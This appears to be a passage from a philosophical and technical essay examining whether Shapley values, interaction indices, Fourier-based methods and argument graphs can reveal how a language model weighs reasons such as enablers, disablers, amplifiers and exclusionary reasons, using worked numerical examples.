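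Three different structures can produce credits of 2 and 2. The benefit and the sentience each add nothing alone, because this model gives no weight to benefits to things that can't feel, and sentience by itself isn't a reason to choose anything. Either of the duplicate reasons is enough to bring the score to 4, and the other then adds nothing. The independent reasons each add 2 whether or not the other is present, and the credits equal the weights only in this case.

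The credits coincide because the formula uses only the joint score and the difference between the separate scores. Adding the same number to both separate scores therefore leaves the credits unchanged. Subtracting 2 from each separate score of the independent reasons gives the benefit and its enabler, and adding 2 gives the duplicates.

Adding 2 to both separate scores also turns the promise with an independent reason against it into the coerced promise. Subtracting 2 instead gives separate scores of 0 and −4 and a joint score of 0. For example, Ruth could have promised to spend Saturday with her sister, which would lower the score for helping her friend by 4, but her sister has released her. The release has no effect alone, but it disables the promise to her sister. The release gets a credit of 2, as if it were a reason to help the friend move, and the promise to her sister gets −2, as if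 it were still partly in force.

Deleting one fact from the full prompt distinguishes the three pairs with credits of 2 and 2. Deleting either fact lowers the score by 4 for the benefit and its enabler, by 0 for the duplicates, and by 2 for the independent reasons. With only two considerations, the credits and one such deletion are enough to work out every value of *v*.

Deletions also fail to distinguish some cases. Deleting either of two independent reasons worth 4 each lowers the score by 4, just as it does with the benefit and its enabler. Deleting either of two irrelevant facts leaves the score unchanged, just as it does with the duplicates. The joint score distinguishes these cases, since it is 8 for the independent reasons but 4 for the benefit and its enabler, and 0 for the irrelevant facts but 4 for the duplicates. Knowing the joint score adds no information to the credits, because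 they already sum to it.

### Reasons that change weight or change sides

On a holist view, the need in the amplifier case has a weight of 2 by default and 5 when nobody else is around to help, and being the only one around has no weight. The need's credit is 3.5, the average of 2 and 5. The amplifier's credit is 1.5, half of the increase it causes. An attenuator gets negative credit, equal to half of the decrease it causes. If the need has a weight of 4, but only 1 when the person caused her own trouble, the need gets 2.5 and her fault gets −1.5, which makes the fault look like a reason to leave her in trouble.

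Multiplication is a common way for one consideration to amplify another. A careful adviser multiplies the size of a benefit by the probability of getting it, so a benefit of 10 with a probability of 0.5 counts as 5. If the baseline is 0 for both, Shapley values give the benefit and the probability 2.5 each. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that when a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, even if one is much larger than the others. They conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative about which input changes matter most in a non-additive model as equal division is in a linear one. This is right about pure products but too strong as a general claim, because in the amplifier case the credits at least rank the need above the fact that amplifies it.

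Averaging can also hide a large effect. The heat lowers the score by 3 on a dry day and raises it by 1 on a wet one, so its credit is the average, −1. In Prakken's example, the jogger finds hot rain so pleasant that it becomes a reason to run. The joint score might then be 2, and heat and rain would each get a credit of 1, although each alone is a reason to stay indoors.

In Dancy's example of someone who enjoys humiliating people, the enjoyment can get a credit of exactly 0. Suppose a model's score for helping somebody do something rises by 3 if they would enjoy it. If the activity is humiliating people, the score instead falls by 2 if they wouldn't enjoy it and by 5 if they would. The enjoyment therefore adds 3 when the activity is something else and subtracts 3 when it is humiliating people, so its credit is 0, and the humiliation gets −5. The null player axiom guarantees a credit of 0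 for any fact that never matters, but other facts can get 0 too, including the enjoyment here, which changes the score by 3 in both cases.

### Outweighed, disabled or excluded

Credits describe outweighing correctly when the score is additive. If a promise adds 4 to the log-odds and an opposing reason subtracts 5, their credits are 4 and −5, which shows that the opposing reason outweighed the promise.

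This is no longer true if the researcher explains the verdict. The promise alone gives a verdict of 1, the opposing reason alone gives 0, and both together give 0. A coerced promise gives the same verdicts, with coercion in place of the opposing reason. In both cases the promise gets a credit of ½ and the other factor gets −½. The two cases have the same *v*, so no calculation from *v* could separate them, with or without averaging.

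Exclusion is hard to detect even on the log-odds scale. Take the parent who promised to spend a bonus by considering only what is best for their daughter. Suppose the expected enjoyment of an espresso machine adds 4 to a model's score for buying it, the promise alone adds 0, and the two together add 0. The coerced promise has the same scores. But on Raz's view, a coerced promise loses its weight, while the excluded enjoyment keeps its full weight. A researcher might be able to distinguish the two cases by asking the model a different question, such as how much the parent would gain from owning the machine. If the model treats the promise as exclusionary, the enjoyment should still count in its answer.

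The benefit and its enabler, sentience, raise the same difficulty. Their scores are symmetrical, so we can't tell from *v* which is which and rely instead on our understanding of the sentences.

### The enabler that outranks both reasons

An enabler can support several reasons at once. Suppose a model is advising on whether to move a creature to a new habitat. The move would let the creature live longer, which adds 4 to the score, and would heal an injury, which adds 3, but neither adds anything unless the prompt also describes the creature as sentient. The score is 7 with all three facts and always 0 without sentience.

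One part of the score is 4 and requires both the sentience and the longer life, so each gets 2. The other part is 3 and requires the sentience and the healing, so each gets 1.5. The sentience therefore gets 3.5 in total, the largest credit of the three. Anyone who read these credits as weights would conclude that the creature's sentience was the model's most important reason for moving it, even though sentience isn't a reason to move it.

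In general, an enabler gets half the value of everything it enables, and the enabled reasons share the other half. If sentience enabled ten benefits worth 1 each, it would get 5 and each benefit would get 0.5. A disabler gets minus half the value of everything it cancels. A threat that cancelled two promises worth 4 and 3 would get −3.5, and the promises would get 2 and 1.5.

A reason also loses credit when it has several enablers. Suppose a model gives a promise a weight of 6, but only if the prompt states that Ruth understood what she was promising and that her friend accepted. The promise and the two conditions each get a credit of 2. If one sentence states both conditions and the researcher counts it as one consideration, the promise gets 3. If the conditions are in every version of the prompt, including the baseline, the promise gets 6. Real models probably respond as if most such conditions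 hold when the prompt doesn't mention them, so the effect would usually be smaller. But the weight of a promise shouldn't depend on how finely a researcher divides the background conditions.

### Why different structures must share credits

With *n* considerations there are 2ⁿ possible sets. The empty set scores 0 by definition, so 2ⁿ − 1 values of *v* can vary freely, but there are only *n* credits to summarise them. Two considerations give 3 values and 2 credits, three give 7 and 3, and twenty give 1,048,575 and 20.

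Each Shapley credit is a weighted sum of values of *v*, so fixing all *n* credits gives *n* linear equations in 2ⁿ − 1 unknowns and leaves 2ⁿ − 1 − *n* of them free. Two considerations leave one number free, the one we added to both separate scores above. Three considerations leave 4 free, and twenty leave 1,048,555.

(Counting alone wouldn't prove this for every imaginable rule. One could pack three numbers into one by interleaving their decimal digits, and recover them later. But nobody would mistake the result for a weight, and the argument does apply to any rule that uses fixed weighted sums, including both kinds of ablation.)

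An additive model can also produce any list of credits by using those numbers as its weights. So credits alone are never evidence that considerations interact. If a researcher reports credits of 3.5, 2 and 1.5, a reader can't infer that one consideration enables another, because the model may have three independent reasons.

The argument proves that information is lost, but not that the loss is serious. If the values of *v* in real cases are close to those of an additive rule, twenty credits could summarise a million scores very well. Whether they are that close depends on the model.

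### Bricks and mortar

An older argument about causes suggests that a different formula would not remove the difficulty. The geneticist Lewontin argues in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006) that when the causes of an event interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign a quantity to each. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to measure their shares of the work by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to split a person's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

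Scientists commonly avoid the problem by using analysis of variance. It divides the differences from the average height, rather than one individual's height, into parts associated with genes, environment and the interaction of the two, plus a random remainder. Lewontin objects that this addresses a different question, and that the results depend on the population.

In a hypothetical garden, plants grow an extra 4 centimetres only if they get both water and fertiliser. If 90% of the plants get water and half get fertiliser, independently of each other, analysis of variance attributes 82% of the variation in height to fertiliser, 9% to water and 9% to their interaction. If those two percentages are swapped, water gets the 82%, even though the plants respond to water and fertiliser in the same way as before.

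Shapley credits also have this dependence if they compare a case with an average. For a plant that got both, the credits are 1.9 for fertiliser and 0.3 for water relative to the first garden's average, and 0.3 for fertiliser and 1.9 for water relative to the second's. Relative to a plant that got neither, they are 2 each. *Diversity and its causes*, which restates Lewontin's argument, raises the question of which population should be the standard. It could be a uniform one, one that suits the researcher's interests, or one that reflects the forces that shaped the actual population. Researchers make much the same decision when they choose comparison prompts for a language model. Analysis of variance at least reports the interaction separately, whereas the Shapley value divides it among the inputs, so the credits don't show whether there was one.

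Lewontin makes an exception for additive effects. If each difference in environment has the same effect for every genotype, the population no longer matters and the analysis does describe how the causes work.

In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober starts with a question that makes sense in classical physics, whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. We can answer it by examining the particle's situation and applying two separate laws, Newton's for the force that mass produces and Coulomb's for the force that charge produces.

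Other writers still try to measure interacting causes. Northcott extends Lewontin's criticism of analysis of variance and proposes a better measure of causal strength to replace it. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) bases partial responsibility for outcomes on partial causal contribution. "Conceptually impossible" seems too strong, since anyone can define a measure and apply it consistently. Lewontin's examples support the more modest conclusion that the facts about what each cause does may not favour one measure over another.

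### Are reasons like bricks or like mortar?

Lewontin's argument applies to a reason and its enabler if we think of them as causes. The model's score rises by 4 when the prompt contains both the benefit and the sentience, and there seems to be no fact about how much of the 4 each produced. A holist can accept this, because when she says that the benefit has a weight of 4 in this situation and the sentience has none, she means that only the benefit favours helping. She isn't dividing causal responsibility, so the argument doesn't refute her claim. But it does suggest that we won't discover weights by dividing a causal effect.

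The argument is stronger when both considerations are reasons. In the earlier example, the friend's relief from pain and the stranger's education are worth 10 and 6 alone but 14 together. Both favour acting, so their roles don't settle how much of the missing 2 to subtract from each. The Shapley value splits it equally and a proportional rule doesn't, and nothing in *v* makes one answer true and the other false.

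There could still be a fact about how the model arrives at 14. One model might count the relief in full and reduce the education by a third whenever somebody is in pain, giving 10 + 4. Another might reduce both. The two would give the same score to every version of the prompt, so we could tell them apart only by looking inside them. This is closer to Sober's physicist, who calculates each force separately before combining them.

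Lewontin's bricklayers support the same conclusion. We measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he lays as they work. Suppose either man would have finished the wall alone if the other had stayed home. The wall would be equally high with one man or both, just as the score is the same with one or both of the duplicate reasons. The Shapley value would therefore give each man half the credit, even if one had laid 300 bricks and the other 100. Similarly, a model might use only one of two duplicate reasons. Credits of 2 and 2 would then be wrong about what happened, even though every score used to calculate them was accurate.

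### Credits as a fair division

A defender of the Shapley value can accept all this and reply that credits were never meant to describe roles. Shapley's rule divides a joint payoff among those who made it possible. Equal shares for a reason and its enabler are sensible for that purpose, because there would be no payoff if either were missing.

Courts have to do something similar when several people contribute to one harm. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld considers whether judges could apportion legal responsibility by comparing causes, and begins with the many things people can mean when they call one cause more important than another. Courts sometimes have to decide who pays before philosophers agree on the meaning, so a consistent and predictable rule is worth having even if it is partly a convention.

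The analogy with fair shares is weaker for the enabler that gets more credit than either of the two reasons. If two labourers could produce 4 and 3 on a landowner's land but nothing elsewhere, the Shapley value gives the landowner 3.5 and the labourers 2 and 1.5. This is a reasonable estimate of what she could get by bargaining, since she can refuse to let them in. A creature's sentience has no such bargaining power and no claim to a share. Its credit can still be defended as showing that the score depends heavily on the sentence about sentience, which is true and may be useful to a developer.

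Unlike a court, a researcher describing a model's reasons does not have to divide the total. With two considerations she can report the three scores in the table, and with three she can report seven. This list is hardly longer than the list of credits and leaves nothing out. The case for credits gets stronger as the number of considerations grows, because the full list becomes too long to read.

The other part of the defence is that credits describe additive choice rules exactly. For such a rule, adding a fact to the empty prompt and deleting it from the full one give the same number, so a researcher can check for additivity with only a few prompts. Twenty facts require 42 versions: the empty prompt, the full one, twenty that contain a single fact and twenty that lack one. If the two numbers differ for any fact, the rule isn't additive. If they match for every fact, the rule may be additive,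 but facts could still interact in combinations of intermediate size.

Lewontin describes how people come to assume additivity without good evidence. Some treat it as the simplest hypothesis or as a first approximation. Others find little interaction in one population and conclude that there is little anywhere, or assume additivity because it suits a conclusion they already hold. Researchers can easily make the mistake of generalizing from one population when they study language models too. If a researcher tests a thousand prompts about promises, and none of the promises were extorted, a promise may add the same amount every time, but she would not learn how the model treats coercion.

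### Regrouping the considerations

Philosophers who defend addition could object that the table gives weight to the wrong things. Restricted Addition, which Tucker defends, covers only fundamental, non-overlapping reasons for fully specified options, with all conditions and modifiers fixed. Three rows of the table violate this restriction by treating coercion, sentience and being the only one around as if they were reasons.

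Fixing the conditions works well in these cases. If every version of the prompt describes the creature as sentient, the longer life adds 4 and the healing adds 3 in any order, so those are their credits. If every version mentions the coercion, the promise gets 0. If every version says you are the only one around, the need gets 5. These are the weights a holist would assign. But the researcher has to know each feature's role beforehand. If she fixed the benefit and varied the sentience, the sentience would get the whole 4.

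The method fails when one fact is both a reason and a modifier. Bert's benefit and Ernie's are worth 10 each alone and 18 together, and Tucker says that each attenuates the other, so that each weighs 9. If we keep either benefit fixed and vary the other, the one we vary adds 8, and 8 + 8 is only 16. No experiment of this kind gives 9, because adding one benefit always makes a difference of 10 or 8. We get 9 by averaging those two differences or by splitting the 18 equally because the benefits are symmetric.

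Ralf Bader has a related objection to letting reasons also modify one another. As Tucker reports it, some moral theories could then be sorted into reasons and modifiers in either an atomist or a holist way, which would make the dispute between atomism and holism trivial. Tucker replies that one way of sorting can still be better than another, as when we consider how a good husband thinks about saving his wife. That reply is sensible in ethics, but when two ways of sorting a model's considerations fit all its scores, we need evidence about how the model works to choose between them, not a standard of good moral thinking.

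Overlap causes a different problem, because the Shapley credits of individual reasons depend on how the reasons are listed. Tucker allows that there may be no uniquely correct list of inputs. Reasons A and B could be weighed as one item, as two, or as three ("A", "B" and "A and B"), provided we subtract whatever we have counted twice. The total is the same each time. But suppose A and B are independent and worth 2 each. Listed separately, they get 2 each. If the prompt also contains "A and B" as a third consideration, the conjunction gets 2 and A and B get only 1 each, even though their weights haven't changed.

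Regrouping sometimes means changing the question instead of the inputs. Sometimes the film and the restaurant clash, so you can enjoy only one. With Nair's strengths, crossing the bridge is then worth 20 for the film alone, 15 for the meal alone and 20 if both are on offer, since you would choose the film. The credits are 12.5 for the film and 7.5 for the meal, and neither matches the strength of its reason. Asking about "cross and see the film" and "cross and have dinner" as separate options recovers the 20 and the 15.

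Evidence works in the same way. In the earlier party example, learning only that John is coming, or only that Bill is, raises the probability that exactly one will come from 20% to about 91%, while learning that both are coming lowers it to 0. On the probability scale, each man's attendance gets a credit of −0.1, as though it were slight evidence against the conclusion. Nair observes that John's coming more fundamentally supports the claim that John comes without Bill. For that narrower claim, John's attendance gets about 0.40 and Bill's about −0.50. For the claim that Bill comes without John, the credits are swapped. By additivity, each man's two credits sum to the original −0.1, but separately they show that his attendance strongly supports one way for the conclusion to be true and rules out the other.

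### Who does the grouping?

A defender of addition would replace heat and rain with a single reason, the misery they cause, and give it a weight of −2. But the prompt mentions only the weather, so somebody has to work out how miserable a run in hot rain would be. Heat and rain interact in that calculation, so regrouping moves the interaction from the weighing into the description of the inputs.

Tucker leaves the task of identifying the basic reasons to first-order normative theory (theories about what actually matters) and admits that it is hard. Nair notes that theories of practical reason disagree about what the fundamental reasons are even in the case of the run. A hedonist might say the fundamental reason is misery, while someone else might say it is the runner's preferences or her health. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about machine learning, where the modeller has to decide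 which features count as players before anyone can calculate a Shapley value.

A model raises the further problem that the right theory of what matters may not fit it. A hedonist researcher could group the facts by how much pleasure and pain they involve, while the model responds to something else, such as how often people in its training data complain about the weather. Her credits would then measure how the model's output depends on her categories.

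The researcher could instead look for a grouping of the facts that makes the scores add up, but some grouping always does. If she puts every fact into one group, the credits are trivially additive and give only the total. In Ruth's case, treating the promise and the threat as one consideration, "an extorted promise", gives it a credit of 0 and the need a credit of 1. These credits add up, and they describe the model better than 1, −1 and 1 did. But the researcher chose this grouping because she already knew that the threat cancels the promise.

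New prompts can test a grouping. If a model responds to misery, a cold wind that makes the run as miserable as hot rain does should lower its score by the same 2, and a shady path that makes the heat easier to bear should raise it. If either prediction fails, the model is responding to something other than misery, or the researcher has misjudged how miserable the run would be.

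## Can interaction scores or argument graphs show what additive credits leave out?

With two considerations, one more number recovers everything that Shapley credits lose. This is the interaction term, the part of the joint score that the two separate scores don't account for:

interaction of *i* and *j* = *v*({*i*, *j*}) − *v*({*i*}) − *v*({*j*}).

For the coerced promise, the promise alone scores 4, the coercion alone scores 0, and the two together score 0, so the interaction is 0 − 4 − 0 = −4. The three pairs that all had credits of 2 and 2 have different interactions. The benefit and the sentience that enables it have an interaction of 4 − 0 − 0 = 4, the duplicate reasons have 4 − 4 − 4 = −4, and the independent reasons have 4 − 2 − 2 = 0.

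Each credit is the consideration's separate score plus half the interaction, so anyone who knows the credits and the interaction can calculate *v*. The coerced promise has a credit of 2, so its score without the coercion is 2 − ½ × (−4) = 4.

The interaction alone doesn't identify how two considerations are related, since it is −4 for both the coerced promise and the duplicates. A positive interaction doesn't always mean that one consideration enables the other. When Ruth's sister releases her from a promise to spend Saturday together, the promise alone scores −4, the release alone scores 0, and the two together score 0, so the interaction is 4. The release raises the score by disabling a reason for staying at home, while sentience raises it by enabling a reason for helping. The two cases differ in their separate scores, which are −4 and 0 for the promise and the release, and 0 and 0 for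 sentience and the reason it enables.

### Interactions among three or more considerations

A third consideration can change how the first two interact. Game theorists handle this with Harsanyi dividends, which Il Idrissi and colleagues trace to a paper by John Harsanyi from 1963. These are the contributions that the rules in the Harsanyi set share out. A set's dividend is its score minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, call the same numbers the Möbius transform and write them in one formula:

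dividend of *S* = Σ (−1)^(*s* − *t*) × *v*(*T*),

where the sum runs over every set *T* inside *S* (including *S* itself), and *s* and *t* are the sizes of the two sets.

In Ruth's case, the dividends are 2 for the promise, 1 for the need, −2 for the promise and the threat together, and 0 for the other four sets. These values exactly describe the invented model, in which the promise adds 2, the threat only cancels that 2, and the need adds 1 whatever else the prompt contains. The credits of 1, −1 and 1 did not show these relationships.

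There are as many dividends as scores, so the dividends lose no information, but they are easier to read than the scores only if most of them are close to 0.

Some ordinary cases need a dividend for three considerations together. Suppose a promise scores 4, a threat cancels that score, and the news that the friend has since withdrawn the threat restores it. The news makes no difference unless the prompt mentions both the promise and the threat. The dividends are 4 for the promise, −4 for the promise and the threat together, and 4 for all three considerations together.

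### Summarising interactions in pairs

Researchers often report interactions only up to pairs, so they have to decide what to do with the 4 that belongs to all three facts. There are several rules for this, called interaction indices.

The Shapley interaction index is the oldest of the three discussed here. It measures a pair's interaction with every possible set of other considerations present and takes a weighted average. The promise and the threat have an interaction of −4 without the withdrawal and 0 with it, so their index is −2.

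*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) leaves each consideration with its separate score. It scores a pair by putting all the considerations in a random order, measuring the pair's interaction in the presence of whatever comes before both, and averaging over the orders. The withdrawal comes before both the promise and the threat in a third of the orders, so that pair's score is ⅔ × (−4) + ⅓ × 0, or about −2.67.

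Tsai and colleagues instead look for the formula that best predicts *v* using one number for each consideration and one for each pair. The formula must be exact for the empty prompt and the full one, and it minimises a weighted sum of squared errors for the other prompts. Without the numbers for pairs, the best formula uses the Shapley values.

| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
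|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 3.33 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Threat | −0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Withdrawal | 1.33 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Promise and threat | −2 | −2.67 | −2 |
| Promise and withdrawal | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Threat and withdrawal | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The first column sums to 6, though the model's score is 4, because the Shapley values in its first three rows already add up to 4 and the other rows add 2. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the index used in this column can inflate interactions. If a model has a three-way term of size *c*, the index gives each of the three pairs *c*/2, or 1.5*c* in all. Their own index gives each pair *c*/3, or *c* in all.

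The other two columns have the right total, but their errors differ. Shapley-Taylor is exact for prompts with one fact and 1.33 too high for every prompt with two. Faith-Shap is wrong by 0.67 for all six of these prompts, so its total squared error is half as large. But it gives the withdrawal a negative score, even though adding the withdrawal never lowers the model's score.

Different interaction indices can describe the same model in opposite ways. Suppose a model recommends an act whenever at least two of three considerations favour it. Dhamdhere and colleagues examine this kind of majority rule, and their index assigns 0 to each single consideration and ⅓ to each pair. They regard this as sensible because no consideration achieves anything alone. The best-fitting formula in Faith-Shap also produces scores that sum to 1, but it assigns ⅓ to each consideration and 0 to each pair, as if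 the three were independent reasons.

Tsai and colleagues explain that the four Shapley axioms no longer single out one rule when extended to interactions, so each index relies on a further requirement. Shapley-Taylor keeps larger interactions out of the terms for sets below the maximum size and assigns them all to sets of the maximum size. Tsai and colleagues object that this favours those sets too much, and they require a close fit to *v* instead. For a measure of weight, keeping a consideration's separate score intact seems more useful than a close fit. With only three considerations, though, the researcher can report the three-way dividend, so there is little reason to force everything into pairs.

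### Measuring what the credits miss

Another option is to keep the credits and report how badly they fit. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) treats Shapley values as the result of a projection. A projection replaces something complicated with the nearest thing of a simpler kind, in this case an additive score. The residual is whatever the projection discards.

In a simplified version, an additive model uses the credits from the coerced promise as its weights. It gives the promise alone a score of 2 and the coercion alone a score of −2. The actual scores are 4 and 0, so the model is 2 too low in both cases. With the duplicates, it is also 2 too low for each reason alone. With the benefit and its enabler, it is 2 too high for each alone.

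The error is the same size in all three cases, so it shows that there is an interaction but not which kind. *Shapley Residuals* proposes using the error to warn practitioners not to overestimate how much insight Shapley explanations give them, which doesn't require knowing the kind of interaction. An independent pair would produce no error, so its credits would not need this warning.

A residual or an interaction term can also come from the choice of *v* rather than the model. For example, a model might add two inputs that both average 0 and have a correlation of 0.8. If both inputs are 1, conditional averages give each input alone an expected score of 1.8, because it also predicts 0.8 for the other. The two together give 2, so the interaction is 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −1.6, even though the model only adds. Interventional averages give an interaction of 0.

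### Interactions in trained models

Dhamdhere and colleagues looked for interactions in a network that judges whether film reviews are positive. They removed words from a hundred test sentences by setting the words' embeddings to zero. Computing the index for every word would have taken too long, so they first used integrated gradients to find a few influential words in each sentence.

In a sentence telling fans of whodunits that they "won't be disappointed", the interaction between the negation and "disappointed" made up 78% of the total change in the output. Another review began "A crisp psychological drama". The word "A" had almost no effect by itself, but its interaction with "crisp" made up 48% of the change. Dhamdhere and colleagues think the network gave "crisp" more force because "A" marked it as coming at the start of the review. "A" therefore behaved like an amplifier in a trained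 network, although it is not itself a reason to think the film is good.

Prompts to language models can be much longer than these sentences. A thousand words form 499,500 pairs, and testing every pair would be slow, even without larger sets. *ProxySPEX* (2025) notes that an earlier framework for computing interaction scores doesn't scale past about 20 inputs, while a method called SPEX can handle about 1,000.

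*SPEX* (2025) uses the Fourier transform, which describes *v* with a different list of numbers. To get the Fourier coefficient for the promise and the coercion, we subtract the average score of the prompts that contain exactly one of them from the average score of the prompts that contain both or neither, then halve the result. That gives (0 − 2)/2 = −1. With two considerations, the interaction term is four times this coefficient, which here is −4.

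Small errors in the scores stay small in the coefficients, whereas dividends can magnify them. The dividend of ten considerations adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so if each score has an independent random error of about 0.1, the dividend has an error of about 3.2. SPEX assumes that *v* is sparse, meaning that only a few coefficients are large. It can then find those few without testing every combination, and a researcher can convert them into Shapley values or interaction indices.

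ProxySPEX adds the assumption that interactions are hierarchical, so that a large interaction among several inputs usually comes with interactions among smaller sets of those inputs. It reports reconstructing language models' outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score inputs one at a time, using a tenth as many runs of the model as SPEX. This is evidence that interactions matter in real language models, since additive scores would otherwise have done as well, but it doesn't show that any of the interactions were cases of enabling or disabling. A hierarchical search might also have trouble with a promise that counts only if Ruth understood it and her friend accepted it, because the three facts interact but no two of them interact without the third.

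### What no calculation from *v* can settle

Even complete knowledge of *v* doesn't determine every reason's role. The benefit and the sentience are interchangeable in *v*, and the coerced promise has the same scores as the excluded enjoyment of the espresso machine. Dividends, indices and residuals can't distinguish the roles in either pair, because they are all calculated from *v*. A rule that treated the benefit and the sentience differently would need some basis other than *v*.

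We could also test a case in which the move would injure the creature instead of benefiting it. A model that cares about the creature would then score −4 with the sentience and 0 without it. Sentience would now lower the score instead of raising it. This suggests that sentience affects how much the benefit or harm counts and doesn't itself favour either option.

But the same can happen with the benefit. If the creature is an aphid and the model is advising a gardener, a longer life for the aphid may count against moving it to a better habitat. A holist can accept this too, because she thinks a reason for an action in one context can be a reason against it in another. The test supports the usual division of roles only if we already have a view about which changes of context are relevant.

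In the espresso machine case, a researcher could ask the model whether the parent's partner should release the parent from the promise about the bonus. If the model treats the enjoyment as excluded, the enjoyment should count in favour of the release, because an excluded reason keeps its weight. If the model treats the promise as a disabler, the enjoyment should count for nothing in this question too. The result is reasonable evidence of how the model treats the enjoyment, provided it handles the two questions similarly.

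### Imposing an order

If swapping two considerations leaves *v* unchanged, one response is to add an asymmetry from outside *v*. In *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), Frye and colleagues drop the symmetry axiom and let the user give some orderings of the considerations more probability than others. If sentience always comes before the benefit, sentience gets 0 and the benefit gets 4. If coercion always comes before the promise, both get 0. A holist would assign the same credits in both cases.

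The first result depends entirely on the order, because putting the benefit first would give it 0 and the sentience 4. Frye and colleagues use causal knowledge to choose the order. This works for the coerced promise, since the threat caused it, and for a person whose own fault caused her need. It doesn't work for the amplifier, because being the only one around doesn't cause anybody's need. Causal knowledge also doesn't determine whether causes or effects should come first. *Asymmetric Shapley values* describes two approaches that order them differently, one of which favours explanations by distant causes.

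The causal knowledge is about the world the inputs describe, not how the model combines them. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* compares the credits for a model that uses only one of two inputs. Suppose a friend has one unit of injury, which causes one unit of need, and the model's score is 4 times the need. Interventional averages give the injury 0 and the need 4. Conditional averages with equally probable orders give 2 to each. Putting causes first gives the injury 4 and the need 0, although the model doesn't use the injury.

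Bucur also describes causal Shapley values, which are based on what the output would be if someone set an input to a given value, as in an experiment. If two inputs are correlated because of a hidden third factor, causal Shapley values give all the credit to the input that the model uses, while asymmetric ones split it between the two. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for both methods, notes that the user has to specify at least part of the causal order. For causal Shapley values, the user must also specify where there may be hidden common causes. The model's scores don't provide any of this information. If a researcher puts sentience first in the order because she thinks it is an enabler, it will get the credits of an enabler, whatever the model does.

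Evidence from inside the model is more promising, because two models with the same *v* can produce it in different ways. If the model treats the enjoyment as excluded, an internal signal of how attractive the machine is might persist without affecting the choice, whereas if the enjoyment is disabled, that signal might disappear. ProxySPEX has measured interactions between attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another. These results are still interaction scores, but the players are heads instead of facts. They can show that two heads work together, but a researcher must find out what each head represents before using the scores to draw conclusions about reasons.

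### Drawing the roles

To build an argument graph, somebody states each argument's role first and then calculates the scores, instead of inferring the roles from the scores. In a quantitative bipolar argumentation graph, each argument has an initial strength between 0 and 1, and arrows show which arguments support or attack which others. A rule called a gradual semantics then determines each argument's final strength.

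Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, study five such rules on graphs without loops. One of them, DFQuAD, works as follows:

- An argument that nothing supports or attacks keeps its initial strength.
- For any other argument, subtract each attacker's final strength from 1 and multiply the results together. Do the same for the supporters, and subtract the second product from the first. If there are no attackers or no supporters, that product is 1.
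- If the difference is positive, the argument's strength rises by that fraction of its distance from 1. If it is negative, the strength falls by that fraction of its distance from 0.

A three-argument example from Kampik and colleagues fits Ruth's Saturday. The topic is "Ruth should help her friend move". "Her sister needs her that day" attacks the topic, and "Nobody else can help her sister" supports the attacking argument. All three start with a strength of 0.5. No argument attacks or supports the last one, so it stays at 0.5. Its support raises the attacking argument's strength by half of the distance to 1, from 0.5 to 0.75. The attack then lowers the topic's strength by three quarters, from 0.5 to 0.125.

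On a holist view, the fact that nobody else can help is an amplifier, and it is shown as one in the graph. The arrow from this fact goes to the sister's need, not to the topic, so without the need the fact has no effect on whether Ruth should help her friend. The graph can also include disablers, because an attacker with a strength of 1 reduces its target's strength to 0. A threat can therefore remove all of a promise's strength without being an argument against going.

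An exclusionary reason is harder to draw in these graphs. It would have to block the step from the enjoyment to buying the machine while leaving the enjoyment at full strength, but arguments in these graphs can attack only other arguments, not the arrows between them. If an exclusionary promise were drawn as an attack on the enjoyment, it would look the same as a disabler.

### How much each argument contributed

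Even with the roles in place, someone may want to know how much each argument contributed to the topic's final strength. Kampik and colleagues compare four measures, which they call contribution functions. Removal deletes the argument and records the change. Intrinsic removal first deletes the arrows that point to the argument, so that it gets no credit for help from its supporters. The other two are the Shapley value and the gradient, the rate at which the topic's final strength changes with the argument's initial strength. In Ruth's graph they give these results:

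| Measure | Sister's need | Nobody else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Intrinsic removal | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Shapley value | −0.3125 | −0.0625 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The topic fell by 0.375. The Shapley values sum to that change, as they do in every graph. The intrinsic removal figures also sum to it here, but may not in other graphs. The gradient gives the two arguments equal numbers because a small increase in either would lower the topic at the same rate.

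Kampik and colleagues then state principles that a measure might satisfy and test each measure under the five rules:

| Principle | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the topic's strength changes, some argument has a non-zero contribution | 2 of 5 rules | 2 of 5 rules | All 5 | 2 of 5 rules |
| Contributions sum to the topic's change | No | No | Yes | No |
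| An argument with no path to the topic contributes 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contributions match the effect of a small change in initial strength | No | No | No | Yes |
| Contributions match the effect of deleting the argument | Yes | No | No | No |

The removal method always satisfies the last principle because it measures an argument's contribution by deleting that argument. The gradient method satisfies the fourth principle for a similar reason.

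Removal fails the first principle when arguments duplicate each other. If two attackers each have a strength of 1, DFQuAD lowers the topic's strength from 0.5 to 0, and either attacker alone would have done the same. Deleting one therefore changes nothing, so removal gives each attacker a contribution of 0. The gradient also gives each 0, while the Shapley value gives each −0.25. Even under a rule that does satisfy the first principle, contributions measured by removal can be misleadingly small. In an example from Kampik and colleagues, a topic has ten supporters of strength 1. Each has a Shapley value of about 0.05, but deleting one lowers the topic's strength by only about 0.001.

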